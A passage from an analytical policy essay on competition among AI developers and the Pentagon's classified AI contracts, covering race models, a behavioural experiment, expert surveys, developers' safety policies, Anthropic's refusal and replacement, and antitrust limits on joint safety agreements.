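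The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. Even if Bessent is right, involvement could mean approving every strike or only deciding to send a weapon out, so the pledge may be as vague as Directive 3000.09.

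### Objections to relying on Congress

Congress is slow to legislate. The Pentagon announced its classified-network agreements in May, before either armed services committee had approved its defence bill, and seven months later there was still no law. But the defence bill is a realistic way to set rules. *Inching in the Right Direction* (Guenther, Jacoby and colleagues, 2025) calls it one of the few regular laws that Congress still manages to pass, and Congress has used it to impose firm limits before. The fiscal 2019 act effectively barred the government from using the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE, and the fiscal 2026 act banned certain foreign AI products such as DeepSeek.

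Even a late law would matter, because a new prohibition would narrow what an existing "any lawful use" contract permits without the parties having to renegotiate it. This gives Congress more influence over Google's agreement than Google seems to have.

A harder problem is that detailed rules can become obsolete. Congress avoided setting technical thresholds in the fiscal 2026 act's framework for assessing AI models, but the first assessments are still not due until 2028. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that strict rules on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review them. But that would weaken the main argument for legislation, because a limit that expires unless Congress renews it may not outlast the president who signed it. Expiry dates make more sense for testing methods than for a rule such as the ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons,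 which does not depend on how good the models are.

Critics can fairly say that a duty to report does not limit what the Pentagon can do. Section 1061 does not stop it from granting a waiver, and section 1535 does not require it to adopt any particular safeguard. Reporting helps only if legislators act on what they learn. Congress has shown some sign of doing so. It first asked for briefings, then annual reports, then notices of waivers, and a committee has now drafted rules. But Liang attributes the recent interest to unease about the Trump administration's policy changes, so the reports may have had little to do with it.

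Classified use is even harder to supervise. The defence committees can receive secret information that the public and most courts never see, so they are better placed than Anthropic or Google to check what the military does. But they depend on the Pentagon for that information, and by July the Pentagon had not given Warren the contract terms she wanted. The Senate draft's record-keeping rule would help only if someone outside the chain of command had the right to see the records.

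## Does competition make developers less careful?

Suppose that two AI developers each have a new model that they could connect to their customers' email and databases. Each firm can wait for an outside reviewer to test the model with those tools, or connect it at once. If both wait, each earns a profit of 4 (in millions of dollars, say). If both connect at once, each earns 2, because neither gets a head start and both have to deal with faults that a reviewer would have caught. If only one connects, it wins most of the customers and earns 5, while the firm that waited earns 1. In this table of made-up profits, the first firm's profit comes first:

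| | Second firm waits | Second firm connects |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm waits** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **First firm connects** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Connecting is each firm's best choice whatever the other does. If the rival waits, a firm earns 5 by connecting and 4 by waiting. If the rival connects, the firm earns 2 by connecting and 1 by waiting. So both connect and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 4 each if both had waited. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless and both see some value in the review.

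A penalty for skipping the review could persuade firms to wait. Connecting always earns a firm 1 more than waiting, so any penalty above 1 makes waiting the better choice if the firm is certain to pay it. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, connecting earns 3.5 against a rival that waits and 0.5 against a rival that connects, while waiting earns 4 and 1. If inspectors catch only a quarter of the firms that skip the review, a firm that skips it pays a quarter of the penalty on average. The penalty must then exceed 4, the amount each firm earns when both wait.

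The example explains how competition could make sensible firms careless, but it does not show that this has happened. It assumes that a firm gains more by going first alone than by waiting along with its rivals, and nobody has published such payoffs for GenAI.mil or any other military system. It also leaves out the people whom a faulty model might harm. A firm with no rivals might still skip the review because the harm would fall on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, harm to others and the contest itself, so ending the contest would not remove the impatience.

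### A formal model of a race

Researchers who study AI races still cite a model from 2013, long before today's chatbots. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
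- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, or how much a team minds if another team succeeds.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Precautions raise *s*, so they make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

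In one version of the model, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of the *n* teams cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, where µ is the importance of skill. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to the team, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so its expected gain is *se*ε/µ. But it already had a one-in-*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). Adding teams or enmity therefore lowers safety, and making skill more important raises it. Once µ reaches *en*, every team takes full precautions.

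Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams know more. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks. When everybody knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, and it takes more care the further ahead it is. With *e* = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
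| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and so does giving teams more knowledge of their own and each other's capability. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take risks than one that can see a rival just behind it. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams can also be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

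In all three versions, the teams take on more danger than they would with full precautions, but the most capable team wins either way.

The finding about knowledge is only a limited problem for critics who want more disclosure, because the teams in the model learn about one another's capabilities, whereas Senator Warren and the other critics mostly want to see contract terms and test results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also summarises a later model that points the other way, by Fudenberg and Koh in 2026, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their level of safety once, while firms in a long race can watch each other and respond, and secrecy makes it easier for one of them to speed up unnoticed.

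Long races can also give selfish firms a reason to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, and if their technology gets ahead of safety, they risk a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms are level, both pause when they are slightly past the safe limit but race when they are far past it. This restraint depends on the disaster ruining the firms. A wrong name on a list of targets could be catastrophic for the person named, but it would probably not put the developer out of business.

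The 2013 model leaves out much that matters for military sales. It has one winner, but the Pentagon has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. It has no customers, laws or lawsuits, and no small accidents that a team could learn from before a large one. It also assumes that precautions always cost speed. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as giving every team the same level of enmity and calculating the final equilibrium without modelling how teams reach it. They were modelling the last stretch before a transformative AI, which has little in common with connecting Gemini to a supply database. The model is useful for working out which conditions make a race dangerous, but its percentages are not forecasts because they depend on the numbers one puts in.

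### How people behaved in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how real people played a similar game. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe one moved it a step and a half and also paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on.

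The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of play money, worth £2. But a winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

In a nine-round game in the 90% group, two players who always chose safe would tie and earn 59 units each. A player who always chose unsafe against a safe rival would win, but would keep the money only one time in ten and earn about 12 units on average. A player who made just one unsafe choice would also win, with only a 10% risk of losing the money, and would earn about 99. Players therefore had no reason to choose unsafe every time against a safe rival, but they had an incentive to do it once, as long as the rival did not do the same.

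| Maximum risk of a setback | Players | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The data did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected players who faced a 90% risk to be more careful than those who faced 60%, but found practically no difference (an effect size of 0.03, where researchers usually call 0.2 small). Players' general taste for risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, also did not predict how they raced. Players in the 10% group, which was added later, chose the unsafe option more often than the other two groups, with small to moderate effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32.

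The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their main predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. Among players who had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe in the next round were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. The effect of falling behind was less clear. After a round in which both had chosen safe, each extra step behind raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a third.

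That last result barely passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it failed when the researchers did not account for each player's first choice (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose unsafe. The word "drives" is therefore too strong. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their figures show associations and do not isolate causes.

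A more basic limit of the experiment is that every player had a rival. Without a group that developed the technology alone, it cannot show whether competition made players less careful. The results suggest that people already in a race pay more attention to their opponent than to the size of their own risk. Executives have lawyers, boards and reputations to consider, so they may behave differently from online volunteers playing for £2. But a real firm might also be bolder, because its mistakes can hurt other people, while the volunteers risked only their own winnings.

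### What AI experts expect

Many experts believe that competition is dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The panel rated the harm from 24 kinds of risk over the next five years on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

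"Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49, almost level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, which topped the list. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance (margin of error 12% to 21.6%) that competition would cause catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as usual. Such harm could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical, affordable countermeasures, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. The experts therefore seem to think something can be done about racing, although the researchers did not ask them what.

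The study cannot show whether competition makes developers careless, because its definition of competition already included that effect. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race between developers or states that increases the risk that they release unsafe systems, and the experts judged how much harm would follow.

The panel also had limits, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Its members were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and specialists tend to give higher odds to extreme outcomes than good general forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. Panel members rated only the risks they felt they knew well, so the number of people behind each estimate ranged from 34 to 163. The study is good evidence that informed people take the problem seriously, but much weaker evidence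 for the figure of 16.6%.

### Why developers want the Pentagon as a customer

The Pentagon's published awards are too small to explain the behaviour of the largest developers. Each of the July 2025 awards had a ceiling of $200 million, or at most $100 million a year over two years. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in December. The award would therefore bring in at most about 0.2% of OpenAI's annual revenue.

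The true share could be lower, because the Pentagon does not have to spend up to the ceiling. It was higher when OpenAI signed, because the company was smaller then. The later classified agreements could be worth much more, but their value is not public. Still, it would be an odd business decision for a firm to risk its reputation for $100 million a year alone.

Access may be worth more to developers than the fee. The test data and briefings that the released contracts allow for would also help a firm design products for other governments. GenAI.mil also makes a developer's model available to a workforce of three million. Staff may want to keep the model they are used to, and their managers will have a say in later purchases.

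Developers also have reason to stay on good terms with a government that both regulates them and buys from them. The consequences of refusing have varied. Google left Project Maven in 2018 and still won a share of a $9 billion cloud contract four years later. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 led the government to designate it a supply-chain risk, which threatened far more revenue than any of the published awards could bring in.

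In the two-firm example, a penalty for connecting too early made waiting the better choice. The government has instead penalised a firm that held back. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for delivering new models adds to the pressure, and a developer might hurry to meet it even without a serious rival. Some of the pressure that looks like competition between developers therefore comes from the government as a customer.

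The public record does not show how much each motive counted. In their statements, the companies stress national security and democratic values, and executives are unlikely to say publicly that they signed out of fear. Internal records of the decisions would be better evidence, but none of the developers has published them.

### Safety policies that refer to rivals

Developers' own safety policies provide more direct evidence that they watch one another. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how it tests for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment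 did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. The clause is reasonable in one respect: if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on ChatGPT may prevent little harm and mostly annoy its users. But if every developer reasoned this way, standards would fall towards those of the least careful firm. The conditions would slow that decline, although OpenAI applies them to itself. Under the framework, its leaders can accept or reject internal recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees them.

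In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said in a separate document on its legal duties that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The clause shows what OpenAI has reserved the right to do, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done it.

Anthropic has gone further in making its promises depend on rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company replaced that commitment in February 2026, when it announced version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also identifies this concern as the company's main justification for the change.

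Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the company's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed it as the latest version (Anthropic, 2026). The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", but says this situation has not yet arisen.

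An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
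| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic makes no firm promise for the case in which a careless competitor is close behind. This is the case that worries people who study races, and the one in which a promise would put the company at the greatest disadvantage. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a small lead takes fewer precautions than one with a large lead. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover.

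Both companies' policies are strong evidence of how developers reason, because the companies name competitors as a cause of the changes in documents that expose them to criticism. The policies are weaker evidence that competition forced the changes, because a company that wanted looser rules for other reasons could also blame its rivals. Both policies deal with catastrophic risks, so neither shows how carefully a developer tests an assistant that orders spare parts.

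### Shorter tests and a pause

OpenAI has also reportedly spent less time on safety testing. The Decoder noted in 2025 that the updated framework followed reports that safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4, released in 2023. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites other press accounts, including a July 2024 Washington Post article in which employees said that OpenAI had "failed" the first test of its promise to make AI safe. The paper concludes that competition is causing "a race to the bottom".

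These accounts fit the theory, but they come from the press and mostly concern one company. A shorter review is also not necessarily worse, since the updated framework relies partly on automated tests, which are faster than manual ones, and a model that differs only slightly from its predecessor may take less time to test. To show that competition reduced care, a researcher would want to know which tests OpenAI dropped, what problems those tests used to find, and whether managers cited a rival's launch date as a reason for dropping them.

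Some conduct goes against the theory. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that developers' decisions can make the danger from AI larger or smaller.

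Anthropic's pause shows that competition does not take away all of a developer's choice. But the pause applies only to general release, which is one part of what a developer does with a model. A company that believes it is ahead can also wait and still expect to stay ahead, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A pause by a developer that thought it was losing would be a better test of whether competition leaves developers a choice.

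Developers in the same market also differ in how careful they are, which competition alone cannot explain. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifices, and with a relatively strong safety culture that he still considers inadequate. Leadership, ownership and staff presumably account for some of the difference.

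### How competition can make firms more careful

Competition can also reward care. Customers want tools that work, so a firm whose agent deletes files or sends an email to the wrong supplier may lose customers to a rival. Since August 2026, staff on GenAI.mil have been able to choose among Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, so they can easily stop using a model that keeps getting part numbers wrong. In the two-firm example, the fear of losing sales after an accident would have the same effect as a penalty. If a firm expected to lose more than 1 on average by skipping the review, it would wait.

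*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) puts this argument in mathematical form. In its model, one company supplies a language model and several others build competing products on it. Competition generally leads the product makers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profits, presumably because each wants to win customers from the others. The supplier of the language model may spend too little, because it does not receive the full benefit of making the model safer.

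This arrangement resembles Palantir's sale of a product built on Claude. If Tsoy's result applies here, integrators such as Palantir have better incentives than developers such as Anthropic, although only the developer can retrain the model. But Tsoy judges outcomes by industry profit and the welfare of those in the market, which leaves out civilians in a war zone.

The market argument works best for faults that customers notice and care about, such as delivering the wrong filter, and less well for errors in intelligence summaries. If the work is classified, a failure is even less likely to damage the developer's reputation, because future customers may not hear about it. Some faults do not bother the customer at all. The Pentagon has an interest in accurate models, but less interest in a model that declines to analyse purchased data about Americans.

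A developer competing for the Pentagon's business has good reason to make its model more accurate, which makes it safer in one sense, and to make it refuse fewer requests, which makes it less safe in another. Google's reported agreement to adjust its filters on request fits this pattern, as does Anthropic's looser usage policy for Claude Gov. However, the Pentagon might have obtained the same terms from a supplier with no rivals, because soldiers and analysts need help with tasks that a public chatbot should decline.

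## Does one company's refusal change what happens?

A company that turns down a military use may lose the business without preventing the use, because the customer can go to a rival. In February 2026 Rozenshtein wrote that if Anthropic held firm, the government would "simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". On this replacement argument, refusing costs the company that refuses and protects nobody. It depends on three conditions:

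- another supplier's model does the job about as well
- the customer can switch before the delay matters
- the refusal does not improve the terms that other suppliers get.

If any of these is false, a refusal may do some good. The customer might have to use a worse tool, wait, or promise the next supplier something it would otherwise have withheld. Some people, like the engineers who resigned from Google, would refuse anyway because they do not want to take part, and that reason does not depend on whether someone else would do the work.

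Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available test, though an imperfect one. Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons but was willing to keep supplying Claude for other work. The Pentagon then chose to remove Claude altogether. The events of 2026 are therefore much better evidence of how easily the military can replace a model than of whether the refusal protected anyone, since no public evidence establishes that the Pentagon has used another company's language model for either of the uses Anthropic ruled out.

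### Rivals willing to step in

Earlier refusals mostly fit the argument that a rival will take the work. When Google left Project Maven in 2018, Palantir quickly took over its contract (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, has since helped US forces carry out strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Sam Altman said OpenAI had also turned down earlier classified deals "that Anthropic took", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*.

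Altman expected the pattern to continue. In early March, days after OpenAI signed its own classified agreement, he told staff that at least one other company, probably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", according to Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). The prediction suited him because it made OpenAI's terms look like the best anyone could hope for. But xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" standard, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported.

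At the same meeting, Altman said he hoped OpenAI would have the best models, which would encourage the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". That remark weakens the replacement argument, because a supplier can insist on conditions if its model is clearly better than the alternatives.

The Pentagon's agreements of 1 May brought eight companies onto its classified networks to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Not all eight are direct substitutes for Claude, since Oracle and Nvidia are better known for cloud computing and chips than for language models.

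Pentagon officials also hoped the deals would "push Anthropic to drop its reservations" about the "any lawful use" standard, according to a New York Times report quoted by Warren. If so, some officials still wanted Claude in May, which suggests they did not think the replacements were as good. The pressure had not worked by 21 October, when *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) described the two sides as still at an impasse.

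### Removing Claude

Officials knew that switching away from Anthropic would be hard. In February one conceded that "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A month later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

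Much of the difficulty of replacing Claude came from its connections to other software. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters story carried in Air Force Times, reported that Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its product as well as change the model. Developers stood to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to searching by hand in Excel. The story also found people delaying the change in the hope of a settlement. Scientific American noted that staff had to remove each connection separately, and that any replacement needed security approval before it could access a classified system.

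Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, but that now looks too pessimistic. PYMNTS relayed claims from people in the industry that the Pentagon had cut its approval process for classified networks from 18 months or more to less than three. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that Palantir's share had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

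Michael wants the switch to look successful, and the 90% figure is his own estimate. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that the military was reportedly still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But their evidence for this is two news reports from March, so it does not contradict his estimate.

Deployment on the Pentagon's unclassified portal was not much quicker. Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026) reported OpenAI's prediction that ChatGPT would be available there in early July. It arrived nearly two months later than predicted, after what the news site Defense One called months of security testing.

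Replacing most of Claude took about six months. The military kept using Claude in the meantime, and Anthropic could not switch it off. The known effects were lost working time and frustrated developers, and no report describes the Pentagon having to postpone an operation. Being hard to replace is of little use to a supplier that cannot withdraw its product. The rush to replace Claude may even have done harm if the shorter approval process skipped useful checks, though it may only have cut waiting time.

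### How well the replacements perform

In March, a contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael was telling reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both.

Both accounts could be accurate, since Michael was describing newer models than the contractor had used. Both also come from people with a stake in the answer. Michael was defending his own policy, and the contractor worked with people who had just learned to use Claude and did not want to start again.

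One anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official was complaining that GenAI.mil offered no API access and no way to build agents or connect the model to an inbox. ChatGPT at home might have saved just as much time, so the comparison isn't strong evidence that Claude is better than other models.

A useful comparison would give each model the same military tasks and count the errors. In July, Warren asked the Pentagon what internal tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different suppliers' models. Until the Pentagon publishes such results, we can say only that Claude was hard to match in early 2026 and that by September the Pentagon's leaders no longer believed it was.

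### Whether other companies got better terms

Anthropic's refusal seems to have helped OpenAI obtain stricter terms. In mid-February the Pentagon was demanding that every developer that wanted to do classified work accept the lawful-use standard. In the last week of the month many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). On 27 February Altman told staff that OpenAI had much the same red lines. That night OpenAI accepted the standard in an agreement that also contained some written limits.

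Altman said that talks about classified work had "shifted into high gear" that week and that the Pentagon had been "flexible on what we needed". The Pentagon had good reason to be flexible, because it was about to cut off the developer whose model it relied on for classified work. But it had also made concessions to Anthropic, offering terms earlier that week that included some of the company's proposed wording on surveillance and autonomy, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Anthropic thought the department could still set those restrictions aside when it saw fit. OpenAI may therefore have accepted something close to what Anthropic rejected.

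The timing of the protests is better evidence. By Monday 2 March, three days after the deal, critics had covered the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices with chalk messages, and Altman had spent the weekend defending the agreement online. OpenAI published its extra wording on surveillance that day. Nolan reports that the backlash also included customer boycotts and the resignation of at least one senior employee, and that Altman promised to renegotiate parts of the deal. OpenAI might have tightened the wording anyway, but three days left little time for anything else to prompt the change. The protesters could also point to Anthropic as a company that had refused.

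Google's agreement in April suggests that the effect did not last. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that on the available evidence it was "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock of LawAI read it as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use, a duty he did not see in the public part of OpenAI's contract. If Anthropic had raised the standard for the whole industry, Google should have obtained terms at least as strong as OpenAI's. Perhaps Google did not ask for such terms, or perhaps the Pentagon no longer needed to offer them because OpenAI and xAI had already signed.

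A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google's deal had drawn less attention, even inside the company, and suspected the hope was that people had "moved on". Even OpenAI's concessions may not have lasted. Warren asked whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were still the same as on 28 February.

### The price of refusing

The replacement argument is right that refusing is expensive, but most of the cost to Anthropic came from government restrictions that went far beyond the lost contract. These restrictions were a deliberate punishment. Before the designation, a senior Pentagon official said the department would "make sure they pay a price", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

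On 20 October, 17 former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, warning that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". According to Vincent, they argued that the ruling would let this and future administrations punish any company that "falls out of favor". The group describes itself as bipartisan, although its best-known members, Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, served Democratic presidents.

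The Pentagon accepted months of disruption to punish Anthropic for refusing. It would have had little practical reason to do so if the refusal made no difference, although its officials may simply have been angry. But the punishment makes it more likely that a rival will replace the next company that refuses, because rivals that saw it are less likely to ask for limits of their own.

### Why staff had more influence in 2018

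Staff can also refuse, and in 2018 they got Google to give up Project Maven. In 2026 Google signed its classified agreement despite the employees' letter and kept it. Nolan and her sources give several reasons for the difference:

- **Jobs.** Layoffs and cost-cutting have made technology workers easier to replace, and companies may think AI can do some of their work.
- **Organisation.** Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven (and is not the article's author), said Google later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She added that technology staff had never been well organised, because employers had usually treated them well.
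- **Information.** Many staff did not know about the agreement or the letter.
- **Rivals and risk.** Google could point to its rivals' similar deals and to what refusing had cost Anthropic.

The explanations based on rivals and risk are the easiest to check. In 2018 no administration threatened to cut Google out of other companies' contracts. The explanations based on jobs and organisation are plausible, but they come mostly from people who opposed the contracts, and no one has measured how much each mattered.

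The employees also asked for more in 2026. Google could satisfy them in 2018 by letting one contract expire, but in the 2026 letter they asked it to give up all classified work, just as the Pentagon was making such work a larger part of its AI plans. Far fewer people signed than in 2018.

OpenAI's concession in March suggests that employees have more influence when customers also protest. Anyone who disliked its Pentagon deal could stop using ChatGPT the same day. Google's business is broader, and its deal provoked less public anger.

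### Could developers agree on limits together?

If every capable supplier refused the same use, the Pentagon would have no supplier for it. In the two-firm example, too, both developers would have earned more from a binding agreement to wait. But US competition law makes such agreements risky. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they normally skip this step and condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output.

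A promise to delay or limit a product can look like a restriction of output. Felstead considers four versions of a scheme, first proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers would pause work when tests found that a model had dangerous capabilities:

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
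| Developers sign a contract with one another | Considerable |
| Each developer signs with the same outside auditor and pauses if any developer's model fails | Uncertain, but lower if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective |
| A law requires it | None |

Felstead does not discuss military sales, but an agreement among developers to refuse the Pentagon a particular use of their models would probably raise the same problem as a contract to pause. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue under the same law, so friendly federal officials cannot remove all the risk.

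On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press (2026) reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could hold safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

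The subscribers may struggle if speeches are their only evidence. Felstead notes that courts have declined to treat companies as conspirators merely because they follow one another's lead. But even a weak case is costly to defend against, and it could make executives more cautious about saying, as Altman did in February, that they share a rival's red lines.

Some senators tried to reduce the risk by securing a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The exemption was not yet law in early December.

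The case for an exemption is strongest for safety research, which does not require companies to agree on prices or on whom to serve. If one developer's agent deletes a customer's files, telling rivals how it happened could prevent the same accident elsewhere. Joint testing can also reveal problems that a developer's own staff miss. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, and Felstead argues that clearer law could allow deeper collaboration.

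An exemption might, however, protect the companies already in the lead. They could agree on tests that a start-up cannot afford, or slow their releases and leave customers paying for older models. Felstead acknowledges that the AI industry is already highly concentrated and cites research by RAND, a policy institute, which found that the market for large AI models has features of a natural monopoly. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could let companies share test results and accident reports while still forbidding them to coordinate prices or release dates.

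A joint limit on military use would be harder to justify than shared safety tests. If all the developers offered the Pentagon the same terms, critics would have a stronger case that unelected executives are making military policy. The developers would also need permission from the government whose conduct they wanted to restrict. Under President Trump's June order, agencies must drop suppliers that repeatedly try to prevent the use of their systems. Congress could impose the same limit without an antitrust problem.

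## Can usage policies and contract terms be enforced after delivery?

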